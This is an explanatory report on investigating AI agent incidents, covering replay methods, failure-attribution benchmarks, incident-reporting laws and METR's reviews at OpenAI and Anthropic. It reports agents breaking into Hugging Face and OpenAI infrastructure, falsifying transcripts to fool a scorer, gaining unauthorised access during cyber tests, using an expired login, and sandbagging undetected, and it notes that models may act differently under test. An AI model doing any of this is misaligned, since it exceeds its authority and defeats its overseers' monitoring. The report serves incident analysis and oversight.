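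Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that anyone who blames part of an agent's history for a failure should change that part and let the agent continue from there. Having a person or another model read the transcript and name the step that went wrong would be quicker, but they object that such a label can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely happened in the same run. Reading the transcript can still help the team decide what to change.

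### How a replay works

1. Freeze the model and its settings. The team requests the exact model version that made the call and uses the same temperature, system instructions, scaffold and tool descriptions as on the day.
2. Restore the context. The team picks a step and gives the model the text it had at that step. In the refund case, this is the prompt that the scaffold sent just before the model wrote the call, if the retailer saved it.
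3. Simulate the tools. A stand-in for the refund tool records each request and returns a realistic reply, but moves no money. Huo and colleagues add that a stand-in should also reproduce how a tool's description affects the agent's reasoning. If the vendor tidied up the description for the test, the replay would miss the suspected cause.
4. Run the original set-up many times. The team decides beforehand what counts as a repeat, in this case any refund call without an order number.
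5. Change one factor, such as the tool's description, and do the same number of runs.
6. Compare how often the call occurred with and without the change.

Rerunning the whole conversation from the customer's first message would use more resources and be less informative. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which describes software that adjusts what an agent keeps in its context, warns that a full rerun may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. Its method keeps everything before the chosen step fixed and edits only what the model sees at that step. The method distinguishes information that is missing, degraded, buried or polluted, and each problem suggests a different edit. The retailer's team could restore an order number that a summary had dropped, correct a garbled one, move it nearer the end of a long conversation, or remove a second number that the agent might have confused with it.

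The replay has to start before any reasoning that the changed factor could have influenced. If the team started it after the line "order number is optional, leave blank", the model would probably leave the number out whichever description it was given, because that line would already be in its context. The team would then wrongly rule out the description as a cause.

### Why one clean rerun proves little

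Several clean reruns can still be luck if the agent only sometimes drops the order number. If each run has the same probability p of producing the call, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing the call at least once, the team needs enough runs to bring that figure down to 5%:

| True rate of the call | Chance that one rerun is clean | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
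| 12% | 88% | 24 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 99% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 2,995 |

The same formula applies if the call never recurs in replay. After 50 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8%, because at that rate 50 clean runs in a row would happen 5% of the time. If every refund carried that risk, a retailer with 3,000 refunds a month would have about 174 bad batches. Fifty clean runs are therefore a weak reason to restore the agent's key.

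### The refund agent in replay

Suppose the retailer's team tests three set-ups, with 100 runs each:

| Set-up | Calls without an order number | Batches refunded in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 12 |
| Tool description explains what a blank number does | 2 | 2 |
| Software enforces the €100 limit on the total | 12 | 0 |

The original set-up repeats the wrong call often enough to study. With 100 runs, the true rate is probably between 6% and 20%. This rate applies only to the replayed conversation, which the team chose because something had gone wrong in it. Overall, the agent could still leave out the number only once in 3,000 refunds, since most conversations may carry almost no risk.

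The clearer description reduces the rate by 10 percentage points. The usual approximation for the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88/100 + 0.02 × 0.98/100), or about 7 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 17 points. The interval excludes zero, so the old wording very probably contributed to the call. Two wrong calls against none in only 20 runs of each set-up would also be a 10-point difference, but chance alone could easily produce it.

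The two remaining calls show that the wording was not the only cause. The true rate with the new description could still be as high as 7%, which is far too high for a call that can refund a whole batch.

Enforcing the limit prevents every refund but doesn't make the agent less likely to attempt one. Because the check acts only after the model has written the call, the team can pass the 100 tool calls from the original set-up through it without running the model again. The result shows that the check would have prevented the loss, but it doesn't help explain why the agent left out the number. The zero in this row is also stronger evidence than a zero from a model, because the team can read the code and confirm that it rejects every request for €9,600, as long as the check comes after the tool has filled in the batch.

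The team should also let the agent continue after the check blocks it. The agent might add the order number and try again, which would be ideal, or it might send 240 separate requests for €40, each of which would pass a check applied to one request at a time.

To find out whether the new description helps in general, the retailer should repeat the comparison with other customers' conversations. A hundred runs from one conversation measure the model's randomness well but include only one way of asking for a refund.

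### Editing the agent's history

A tool description is easy to swap. Pakhomov and Nijkamp identify four ways to test explanations that blame something the agent read or did earlier:

| Edit | How the retailer could use it |
|---|---|
| Repair an earlier error | Correct a summary that dropped the order number |
| Change who appears to have said something, but keep the words | Move "the manager always approves these" from the customer's message to a tool result |
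| Replace part of the history with neutral text of the same length | Swap forty messages about a kettle for forty uneventful ones |
| Insert an error into a clean history | Add an outdated order number to a conversation that went well |

The third edit separates the effect of the conversation's length from that of its content. If the agent still leaves out the number after forty uneventful messages, length alone may be enough to cause the problem.

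The second can reveal an influence that the agent's reasoning doesn't mention. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models explicitly corrected wrong claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when researchers moved the claims, word for word, from the model's own reasoning to messages from users, tools or memory. An agent may therefore fail to correct a mistake in its own earlier text that it would correct if the same words came from another source.

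An edited history also has to match the state of the simulated systems. Suppose the team changes the history to show that the agent refunded one order, but the simulated payment account still lists 240 refunds. The agent would face a contradiction that could never have arisen in real life, so the team would learn little about the incident from its response.

### When a replay misleads

A simulation can leave out a detail that nobody thought to record. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with saved states from an agent benchmark in which tools sometimes fail at random. They replaced the model with a fixed set of rules, so any difference between runs had to come from the environment. When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 runs restored from saved states differed from the originals, and when tools failed 20% of the time, 20 did.

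The saved files were identical, but they didn't include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved and restored that position too, all 24 runs matched. Before this fix, five copies restored from the same file had always matched one another but differed from the original run. A team that only compares its replays with each other could therefore miss the error, and should also compare an unedited replay with the record of the incident. The experiment doesn't show that such errors would mislead an investigator about the cause, because the differences never changed the final result.

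The refund tool also depends on a hidden detail, the contents of the current batch. If the test copy's batch holds one order instead of 240, leaving out the order number looks harmless.

A researcher can avoid some of these problems by building the whole environment. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, simulate the back office of an online retailer, with refunds, cancellations, stock and emails. Before each test, their software repeats the recorded actions and checks that every tool reply matches the original byte for byte. A real retailer can rarely do this for a whole run, because it doesn't control its suppliers' systems. A replay that starts just before the wrong call needs much less simulation. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) adds that matching tool replies show only that a reconstruction is fit for further analysis, not that a proposed repair would work.

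The team may be unable to repeat a run exactly if the model is on a developer's servers, even at the same settings. It can still compare rates over many runs, as in the refund example, but it can't trace how changing one word altered a single run.

The developer may also have retired the model. If its successor also leaves out the number less often under the clearer description, the wording is probably a problem for more than one model. But a clean result from the successor is weak evidence about the old model, so the retailer should run its replays soon after an incident, or ask the developer to run them before withdrawing the version. An operator that runs a model with downloadable weights can keep a copy for as long as it likes.

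A model may also behave differently if the prompt looks like a test. A customer called "Test User 1" or a payment tool that answers instantly could be enough to suggest one. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when told to, which makes this possibility harder to dismiss. The team should use the original prompt and realistic tool replies, and search the chain of thought for remarks about testing, although finding none wouldn't rule out that the model suspected a test. If the agent behaves perfectly in every set-up, including the original, the replay has failed to reproduce the problem, and the result doesn't rule out the model as the cause.

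### Finding the decisive step automatically

Replay can test a suspected cause, but in a run of a hundred steps the team may not know which step to test first. Automated failure attribution is meant to find the decisive step, usually by giving the record to a language model.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the field's first benchmark, Who&When. It contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that require web research. Software designed 126 of the systems, and their runs have at most ten steps. People designed the other one, and its runs have up to 130 steps.

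Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error as one whose correction would turn the failure into a success. If a failure has several such errors, they choose the earliest. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and the step at fault. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled those by discussion.

The benchmark tests three ways of using a model as the investigator. These are the results for GPT-4o, averaged over both parts of the benchmark, with and without access to the correct answer:

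| Method | What the model reads | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | The whole log | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | One more step at a time, until it sees an error | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | The whole log, then the half it suspects, and so on | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | Nothing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading the whole log helped the model identify the agent, but it found the exact step less often than a random guess would. On the longest logs, all three methods almost never found the step. They did better when their results were combined over many runs, and all three correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error in the hand-built system. An operator with a hundred failures could therefore learn which component to examine, even if they couldn't trust the answer for any single failure.

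### Checking each step against rules

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives the model more information by adding a log of rule violations. The software writes rules for the run based on the tools' input formats, the operator's policy if there is one, and what has happened so far. Each rule has a condition that determines when it applies and a test that the step must pass. The software checks every step and logs each violation with its evidence. The model then uses the log to choose the first error from which the agent didn't recover.

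For the refund agent, one rule could require every call to the refund tool to include the order number from the customer's message. This rule would catch the blank field immediately. A rule based only on the tool's input format would let the call pass, because the format marks the number as optional. A rule based on the €100 limit would flag nothing until the tool reported 240 refunds. Rules that software derives from a faulty tool or policy can contain the same fault.

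Barke and colleagues labelled 170 failed runs to test the method. On retail customer service tasks, it found the right step in 42.7% of runs, compared with 29.9% for the same model without the violations. On a system that diagnoses cloud outages, the method reached 82.5%, but those runs typically have only three main steps, and the model reached 80.2% without the violations. On the long runs of a general-purpose system, the method reached about 36%.

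The evidence log can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. In one run, an agent wrongly believed it had downloaded a file, but the software identified a much later safety block as the cause of the failure. In a breakdown by failure type, the software also never correctly labelled failures that arose because the agent lacked complete information from the user. These made up a third of the retail failures, so this weakness matters for a refund agent.

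The cheaper version of the software costs about $0.18 per run, while a person needs roughly 20 minutes. An operator can therefore afford to use it on every serious incident, as long as someone reads the evidence behind each violation.

### Tracing an error back to its source

The most obvious mistake in a log may come long after the one that caused the failure. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this downstream contamination. In one of their examples, an agent clicks the wrong link, and its failed attempts to recover look worse than the click.

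*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause of a failed run by tracing which steps depend on which. A model first works out how the task should have gone, without reading the agent's intermediate steps, so that the agent's mistaken reasoning doesn't influence it. It then compares the run with this expectation and labels the links between suspicious steps. One step may follow from another, correct it, introduce a new error or have no influence on it. FALAT discards steps that only pass on an earlier mistake, then assesses whether correcting each remaining step would have prevented the failure.

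FALAT's best accuracy at identifying the right step on Who&When is 46.0% for the short runs and 29.1% for the long ones, with a different underlying model for each. Accuracy on the long runs is up to 53.4% if answers within five steps of the right one count. A model judges what would have happened with a correction, but FALAT doesn't carry out the correction, so its answer is still a hypothesis.

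Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues instead use the internal workings of a small open model as it processes failed runs in which nobody has marked the decisive step. Their software, SOAP, learns what ordinary steps look like in the model's internal representations and gives unusual steps a high score. It then uses the model's attention (a measure of how much each part of a text draws on earlier parts) to pass some of that score back to the earlier steps they depend on.

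SOAP found the right step in 47.6% of the short runs and 34.5% of the long ones. It learns without labelled steps, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used some to choose its settings, so an operator would still have to label a few runs. It also needs a collection of past failures, which a retailer investigating its first bad refund won't have.

### Better records and better models

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that Who&When makes the task artificially hard because its logs include what agents wrote but not what they read. They estimate that developers couldn't reliably find the cause in at least 21% of its cases. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with full inputs, tool logs and settings.

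An agent that could search these full records found the right step in 30.3% of runs and the right component in 65.9%. Without the inputs and settings, it found the right step in 17%. Letting it rerun the system from suspected steps raised its accuracy on steps from 30.3% to 33.3%. On these tasks, including the inputs and settings helped far more than allowing reruns, although the reruns were fairly simple.

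Newer models also do better without special methods. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked several commercial models directly for the failing step. The table compares two of them with the other results on Who&When:

| Approach | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 20.4% | 7.9% |
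| FALAT | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| SOAP | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 52.4% | 35.7% |

These figures can't be used as a ranking, because the studies used different parts of the benchmark under different conditions. Judging by the percentages, the commercial models appear to have been tested on only 28 long runs, so each run counts for more than three percentage points. Newer models may also have been trained on the benchmark, which has been public since 2025. Still, the simplest approach now seems to perform about as well as the specialised ones, so an operator could reasonably start with a strong general model.

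Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the failing step from the internal activity of small open models. For Qwen 7B, a probe found the step in 47.6% of the short runs, while the best way of asking the model found it in 14.3%. They conclude that the models' internal activity contains information about the failure that doesn't appear in their answers. Part of the gap may instead arise because the probes learned from labelled examples, while the models had only the prompt. An operator can't use this method on a commercial model without access to its internal activity.

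### Testing the proposed step

Several methods do carry out the correction. *CausalFlow* (2026) changes single steps and reruns what follows, which turned a substantial share of failed runs into successes without restarting them. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the same model regenerate one step many times and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. It can also divide responsibility for an outcome among steps that interact. Its tests used artificial cases with known causes, so it is unclear how well it works on real incidents.

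Canale and Soulis use replay to score a model that investigates failures. The model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the state just before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue from there five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action and subtracts the second success rate from the first. The runs with the original action serve as a control, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt without help.

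On 62 failures, the best of 13 models raised the agent's success rate by 51.3 points more than the control did. None of the differences between models was statistically reliable, and there were five failures that no model could repair. Canale and Soulis also cite a finding by Naagarajan and Streif that a program which always blames the last step would be right 67% to 96% of the time on existing test sets. In Canale and Soulis's own test, forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its result by 17.1 points, so always choosing the last step doesn't work there.

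A successful repair may not reveal the cause. If an agent immediately cancelled the 239 refunds, it would rescue the run without explaining why the order number was blank. A model that is good at repairing failures afterwards may still be poor at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repair, but the weakest of five models at stopping a mistake during the run.

### Using the results in an investigation

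An operator can use automated attribution to shortlist steps to replay. On long runs, the tool picks the wrong step more often than the right one, so its result isn't reliable enough for a report that may be used to decide who pays. But if it suggests step 40 of a hundred, the investigator can read steps 35 to 45 first and replay the most likely candidates. If none of them changes how often the call occurs, the investigator should look elsewhere in the run. The refund trace has only six entries, so the retailer can read them all without the tool.

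A tool's answer may be marked wrong even when it is defensible. In TraceElephant, experts labelling runs independently reached an agreement of 0.64 on which step was decisive, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The benchmarks also define the decisive step differently. Suppose one agent makes an error and another, whose job is to check it, fails to catch it. Under Who&When's definition, the decisive step would be the original error if correcting it would have saved the run, whereas under TraceElephant's it would be the missed check. An investigator should state which definition the report uses, because the two definitions can assign the failure to components from different companies.

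All these benchmarks mainly cover failed tasks, but an agent can make an unauthorised call in a run that succeeds. The customer who asked for €40 received it. A test that checked only that refund would count the run as a success, and the run would then contain no decisive error under Who&When's definition. Canale and Soulis's checker would detect the other 239 refunds because it compares every refund in the final state with the expected ones, but few operators have such a complete list of expected outcomes.

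Sometimes a task succeeds because of the unauthorised call. When the agent cancelled a delivery with a login from a courier contract that had ended, it should have told the customer that it couldn't cancel it, but a tool that measures task success would score that response as a failure. The investigator should therefore check whether the agent made an unauthorised call rather than whether the task failed. The decisive step is then the earliest one whose correction prevents that call, and a replay should count such calls even in runs where the customer gets what they asked for.

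## Who must be told, and who should investigate

The retailer can't wait for its replays to finish before it tells anyone. Some reports are due within hours or days, long before the team can know why the agent left out the order number. One call can also trigger reporting duties under several laws, each with its own definition of an incident, deadline and recipient.

### The main reporting laws

The table covers six sets of rules that could apply to an agent's call in Europe or the United States. The last column applies them to the 240 refunds.

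| Rule and start date | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who reports to whom | The refunds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 (May 2018) | A breach of security that destroys, loses, alters or exposes personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | Controller to the data protection authority | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027) | A high-risk system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Provider of the system to the market surveillance authority | No |
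| EU AI Act, Article 55 (August 2025) | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Model developer to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
| California, SB 53 (January 2026) | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Model developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or to a suitable authority such as the police if the danger is imminent | No |
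| New York, RAISE Act (1 January 2027) | Much the same as in California | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Model developer to an office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
| DORA, the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance (January 2025) | A major incident in a financial company's computer systems | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware | Financial company to its supervisor | No |

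Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor, which only handles the data for the controller, must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. If the breach is likely to put people at high risk, the controller must also tell those people. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline for notifying the regulator to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches, so an operator should check which version applies.

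The AI Act has separate rules for systems and for models. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and some AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The 2026 Omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so Article 73 will apply to few systems before those dates.

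Article 55 covers the largest general-purpose models, which the Act presumes to pose systemic risk if their training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The article sets no specific number of days for reporting an incident, but developers can sign a Code of Practice that does, to help show that they comply. The Code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

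California's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk by the prospect of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
- The developer loses control of the model, and a death or injury results.
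- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The deadlines also start at different moments. Suppose a bank's agent emails account statements to the wrong customers at 09:00 on a Monday. Staff notice at 11:00 and classify the incident as major at 15:00. The first DORA notice is due at 19:00 that day, and the GDPR's 72 hours end at 11:00 on Thursday. If the bank sends the DORA notice at 19:00, it must send a second report by 19:00 on Thursday and a final one within a month after that.

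Under Article 73, a provider must investigate a serious incident, but until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A well-meaning engineer who patched the tool on the first evening could break this rule.

### The refunds and other cases under these laws

The retailer probably doesn't have to report the 240 refunds to any regulator. A support agent that issues refunds isn't a high-risk system, and €9,560 isn't serious harm to property. The state laws apply to model developers and concern far more serious events. The payment provider is a financial company under DORA, but its systems worked normally.

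The GDPR is the hardest rule to judge here. The agent changed customers' order records without permission, which a cautious lawyer might call an accidental alteration of personal data. The likely harm to customers is a confusing email and perhaps a delayed parcel, which hardly amounts to a risk to their rights. If the change does count as a breach, the retailer needn't notify anyone but must still record the facts, the effects and the repairs.

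The answer would be different if the shop's software had sent each refund email to the wrong customer, with somebody else's name and order in it. The retailer would then have disclosed personal data and might have had 72 hours to report it. Deleting personal data can also be a breach, even if nobody reads it. In the PocketOS incident, rental companies lost access to their customers' bookings. If the GDPR had applied, PocketOS would probably have been a processor that had to tell the rental companies, each of which would then have had to assess the risk to its own customers.

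Even the attack on Hugging Face may not meet California's definition. No deaths or injuries have been reported, so it would qualify mainly under the part about deceiving the developer. The agents did falsify parts of their transcripts, but METR found that this was aimed at fooling a scoring program, not people. A lawyer could still argue that tampering with logs subverts monitoring, whoever the intended audience is. Legislators may want to reconsider a definition that leaves it unclear whether the best-documented break-in by AI agents must be reported.

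### Telling those affected, the vendor and the model developer

The people and companies on the receiving end of a call may not know that anything happened, so there is reason to tell them as well as any regulator the law requires. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during cybersecurity tests. By then it had reached two of them, neither of which had detected the activity, and was still trying to reach the third. Anthropic later found a fourth incident and, by 9 September, had notified everyone affected.

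A notice to an affected company should let its staff start work straight away. They need the times of the calls, with the time zone, the accounts and network addresses involved, the credentials to replace, and a person to phone. An explanation of why the agent made the calls can follow.

The retailer should tell the agent's vendor because other shops may use the same refund tool. If a blank order number refunds a whole batch at one shop, it will presumably do so at the others. The vendor can change the default for all of them at once, which the retailer cannot do. The model developer is less likely to act on one missing order number, but it may see a pattern if several operators report that the model leaves out fields marked as optional. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires an operator that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform first the provider, and then the importer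 or distributor and the authorities.

The retailer should also read its insurance policy and its contract with the payment provider, since either may require prompt notice. If it reports late, it could lose cover for the loss, even if it had no duty to tell a regulator.

### The Medicare case

Such notice can come very late. In a case involving OpenAI and Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the access took place on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. A hearing followed in October.

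There were two delays, and they have different remedies. The first was the period of at least 44 days before OpenAI knew about the incident. Better monitoring might have shortened it, but reporting deadlines would not have, because nearly all of them start when a company becomes aware of an incident or later.

The second delay lasted between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI made the discovery. A company may need some of that time to confirm which system its agent reached and what the agent did there. But the company can send a short first notice with the date, the system and the addresses involved, and say that it is still investigating.

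Early notice matters especially here because data breach laws mostly bind the organisation that holds the data. Australia's Privacy Act gives an organisation 30 days to assess a suspected breach. Once it has reasonable grounds to believe serious harm is likely, it must notify the Information Commissioner and the people affected as soon as practicable. If the organisation doesn't notice that an outside agent has accessed personal information, it can't begin this assessment until the agent's operator tells it. The GDPR has the same gap, since its 72-hour notification period starts only when the controller of the accessed data learns of the breach, even if the agent's operator already knows.

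### Voluntary databases

An operator can also report an incident to a public database so that others can learn from it. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and groups published reports about the same event. The OECD's incident monitor draws on news coverage. A report on the refund case could help another retailer that is about to install the same tool, even though no law requires the first retailer to publish one.

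These records are better for finding incidents than for explaining them. Ezell and colleagues point out that existing reporting processes rely largely on public data, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought or browser history. A reader who learned from an entry that an AI agent had issued 240 refunds would not learn whether the prompt contained the order number.

The dates in incident databases can also be misleading. AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5* lists an incident in which the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and compromised a real security company. The entry is dated 30 July 2026, which is when Anthropic disclosed the incident, but the package was published earlier. Anyone who used the entry's date to measure the response time would get it wrong. In this case, researchers can also consult the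 transcript of the run, which Anthropic has published.

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from an incident database. It may list ten bad refunds by one company's agents and two by another's, but not that the first company handled a hundred times as many refunds in total. The number of articles about an incident doesn't show how strong the evidence is either, since most of them may repeat one company's statement.

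### What a good report contains

A useful report separates what the investigators know from what they infer, and states what they haven't found out. The retailer's could look like this:

| Part | What the retailer could write |
|---|---|
| Facts | One customer asked for €40. The payment provider's log lists 240 refunds, worth €9,600. |
| Cause | The tool refunds the whole batch if the order number is blank. The key had no cap, and nothing checked the total. |
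| Confidence | Certain about the tool, because the code and a test copy agree. Fairly confident that the word "optional" contributed, because a clearer description cut the wrong call from 12 to 2 in 100 replays. |
| Remedy | The tool now rejects blank order numbers, and the key has an hourly cap. The retailer cancelled 150 refunds, 60 customers paid again, and it wrote off €960. |
| Unknowns | Why the agent still left out the number twice with the clearer description, and how often it does so in other conversations. |

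The row on confidence is the easiest to leave out, but a report without it can mislead readers if its conclusions later change. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude regularly wrote that the internet it was attacking was a simulation. On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It now thought that Claude had been reckless, and that its reasoning had been biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated despite considerable evidence against this. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

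Anthropic changed its mind partly because of replays in which its researchers edited the evidence shown to the models. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, had identified its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It became much less likely to proceed when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. "The model thought it was in a simulation" would therefore have been a poor explanation for both models' behaviour.

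The number of incidents also rose from three to four. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set with internet access, and staff found the fourth incident in August while assembling transcripts for METR. A wider search then covered about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. These later findings don't make the July disclosure a mistake, because waiting for certainty would have delayed telling the affected organisations, but Anthropic could have called its account of the cause provisional.

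OpenAI's 37-page report on the Hugging Face attack has a different weakness. It omits the prompt that OpenAI gave its agents, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Without it, readers can't judge whether the agents broke a clear rule or exploited a vague one. METR's report, published the same day, partly fills the gap. According to METR, OpenAI instructed the agents to use only one specific vulnerability and warned them that any other approach would fail.

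### What METR wants from an outside investigation

A company that investigates its own agent holds nearly all the evidence and has a strong interest in the result. In July, before it examined the Hugging Face attack, METR called for AI companies to log agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst cases in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises METR's proposal that independent researchers lead these investigations, or at least review them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

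METR wants such an investigation to establish what the agent did and why, including whether it deceived people, colluded with other copies of itself or would have gone further under other conditions. METR also wants it to establish how the behaviour arose, for instance whether particular training runs reinforced it, and whether the developer's planned remedy would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower first inquiry could give the public the basic facts sooner.

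The terms that OpenAI agreed with METR and Redwood Research on 29 July were much closer to the narrower version:

| What METR's proposal asks for | What OpenAI allowed |
|---|---|
| Weeks or months | Six days on the premises, after an initial plan for two |
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI selected, with no direct access to its infrastructure |
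| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigators had seven questions to answer. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI added one about whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded questions about whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, how well the safeguards worked and how well OpenAI had investigated.

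OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. METR had given OpenAI a private version with more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty and required METR to paraphrase others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

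### The objections and METR's defence

Critics objected to almost all of these terms. They thought three people were too few for the amount of material. The period excluded the agents' earlier activity and their later takeover of parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the questions didn't cover the cause. The investigators couldn't test the main model, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their analysis, although it had taken part in the attack. Some critics refused to call the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and METR needs OpenAI's goodwill to be invited back.

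The objection about dates matters in practice because the Medicare access of 18 June fell eight days before the period began. METR was also not asked to establish whether agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. The end date matters too. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but agents had obtained administrator access by the 19th and could have edited or deleted messages before then. METR thinks this unlikely but couldn't check because it had no transcripts from those days.

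METR's lack of access to the model is harder to blame on a wish to hide something. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't use the model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That is a sensible precaution with a model that has just led a break-in, but it also prevents investigators from replaying the incident with it. A developer could avoid this conflict by keeping an isolated copy that investigators may run under supervision.

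METR defends the arrangement on several grounds. It took no payment, although it accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI brought METR in while OpenAI's own investigation was still under way, and staff answered questions openly. When METR complained that the first set of about 285 transcripts it received was too selective, OpenAI invited it back and supplied a much fuller set. METR hopes this will set a precedent and worries that harsh treatment would discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators.

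METR admits that this worry affected judgement calls while it was drafting and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. The admission is to its credit, but it supports the critics' main point that an investigator, however honest, isn't fully independent if it has to consider whether the subject will invite it back.

The report is still much better than nothing, and its findings on the scale of the attack and the falsified transcripts are unflattering to OpenAI. Readers can give considerable weight to what METR says it found, but they should infer very little from what the report doesn't mention, because OpenAI chose the dates, the questions and much of the data.

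### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's incidents are a second test of how such an inquiry can work. On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it was planning a review with METR. By 9 September, it had signed an agreement covering all four incidents. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

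As written, these terms are considerably better than OpenAI's, because they allow eight weeks instead of six days and let METR look for a broader pattern. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended on 4 November. METR published a report on Anthropic the next day, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* makes clear that that report is separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents.

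It is easy to confuse that inquiry with METR's other work at Anthropic, which has had different terms:

| Work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of a section on misalignment, 20 October | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
| Review of a section on automated research, 5 November | A private version of the Risk Report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
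| Embedded team, announced 15 October | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams do | No veto; narrowly defined redactions that METR may publicly question |

The first row comes from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who expect different terms in future. The second comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and the third from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees now have company hardware and office space at Anthropic, but they still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could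 publish because they feared leaking trade secrets.

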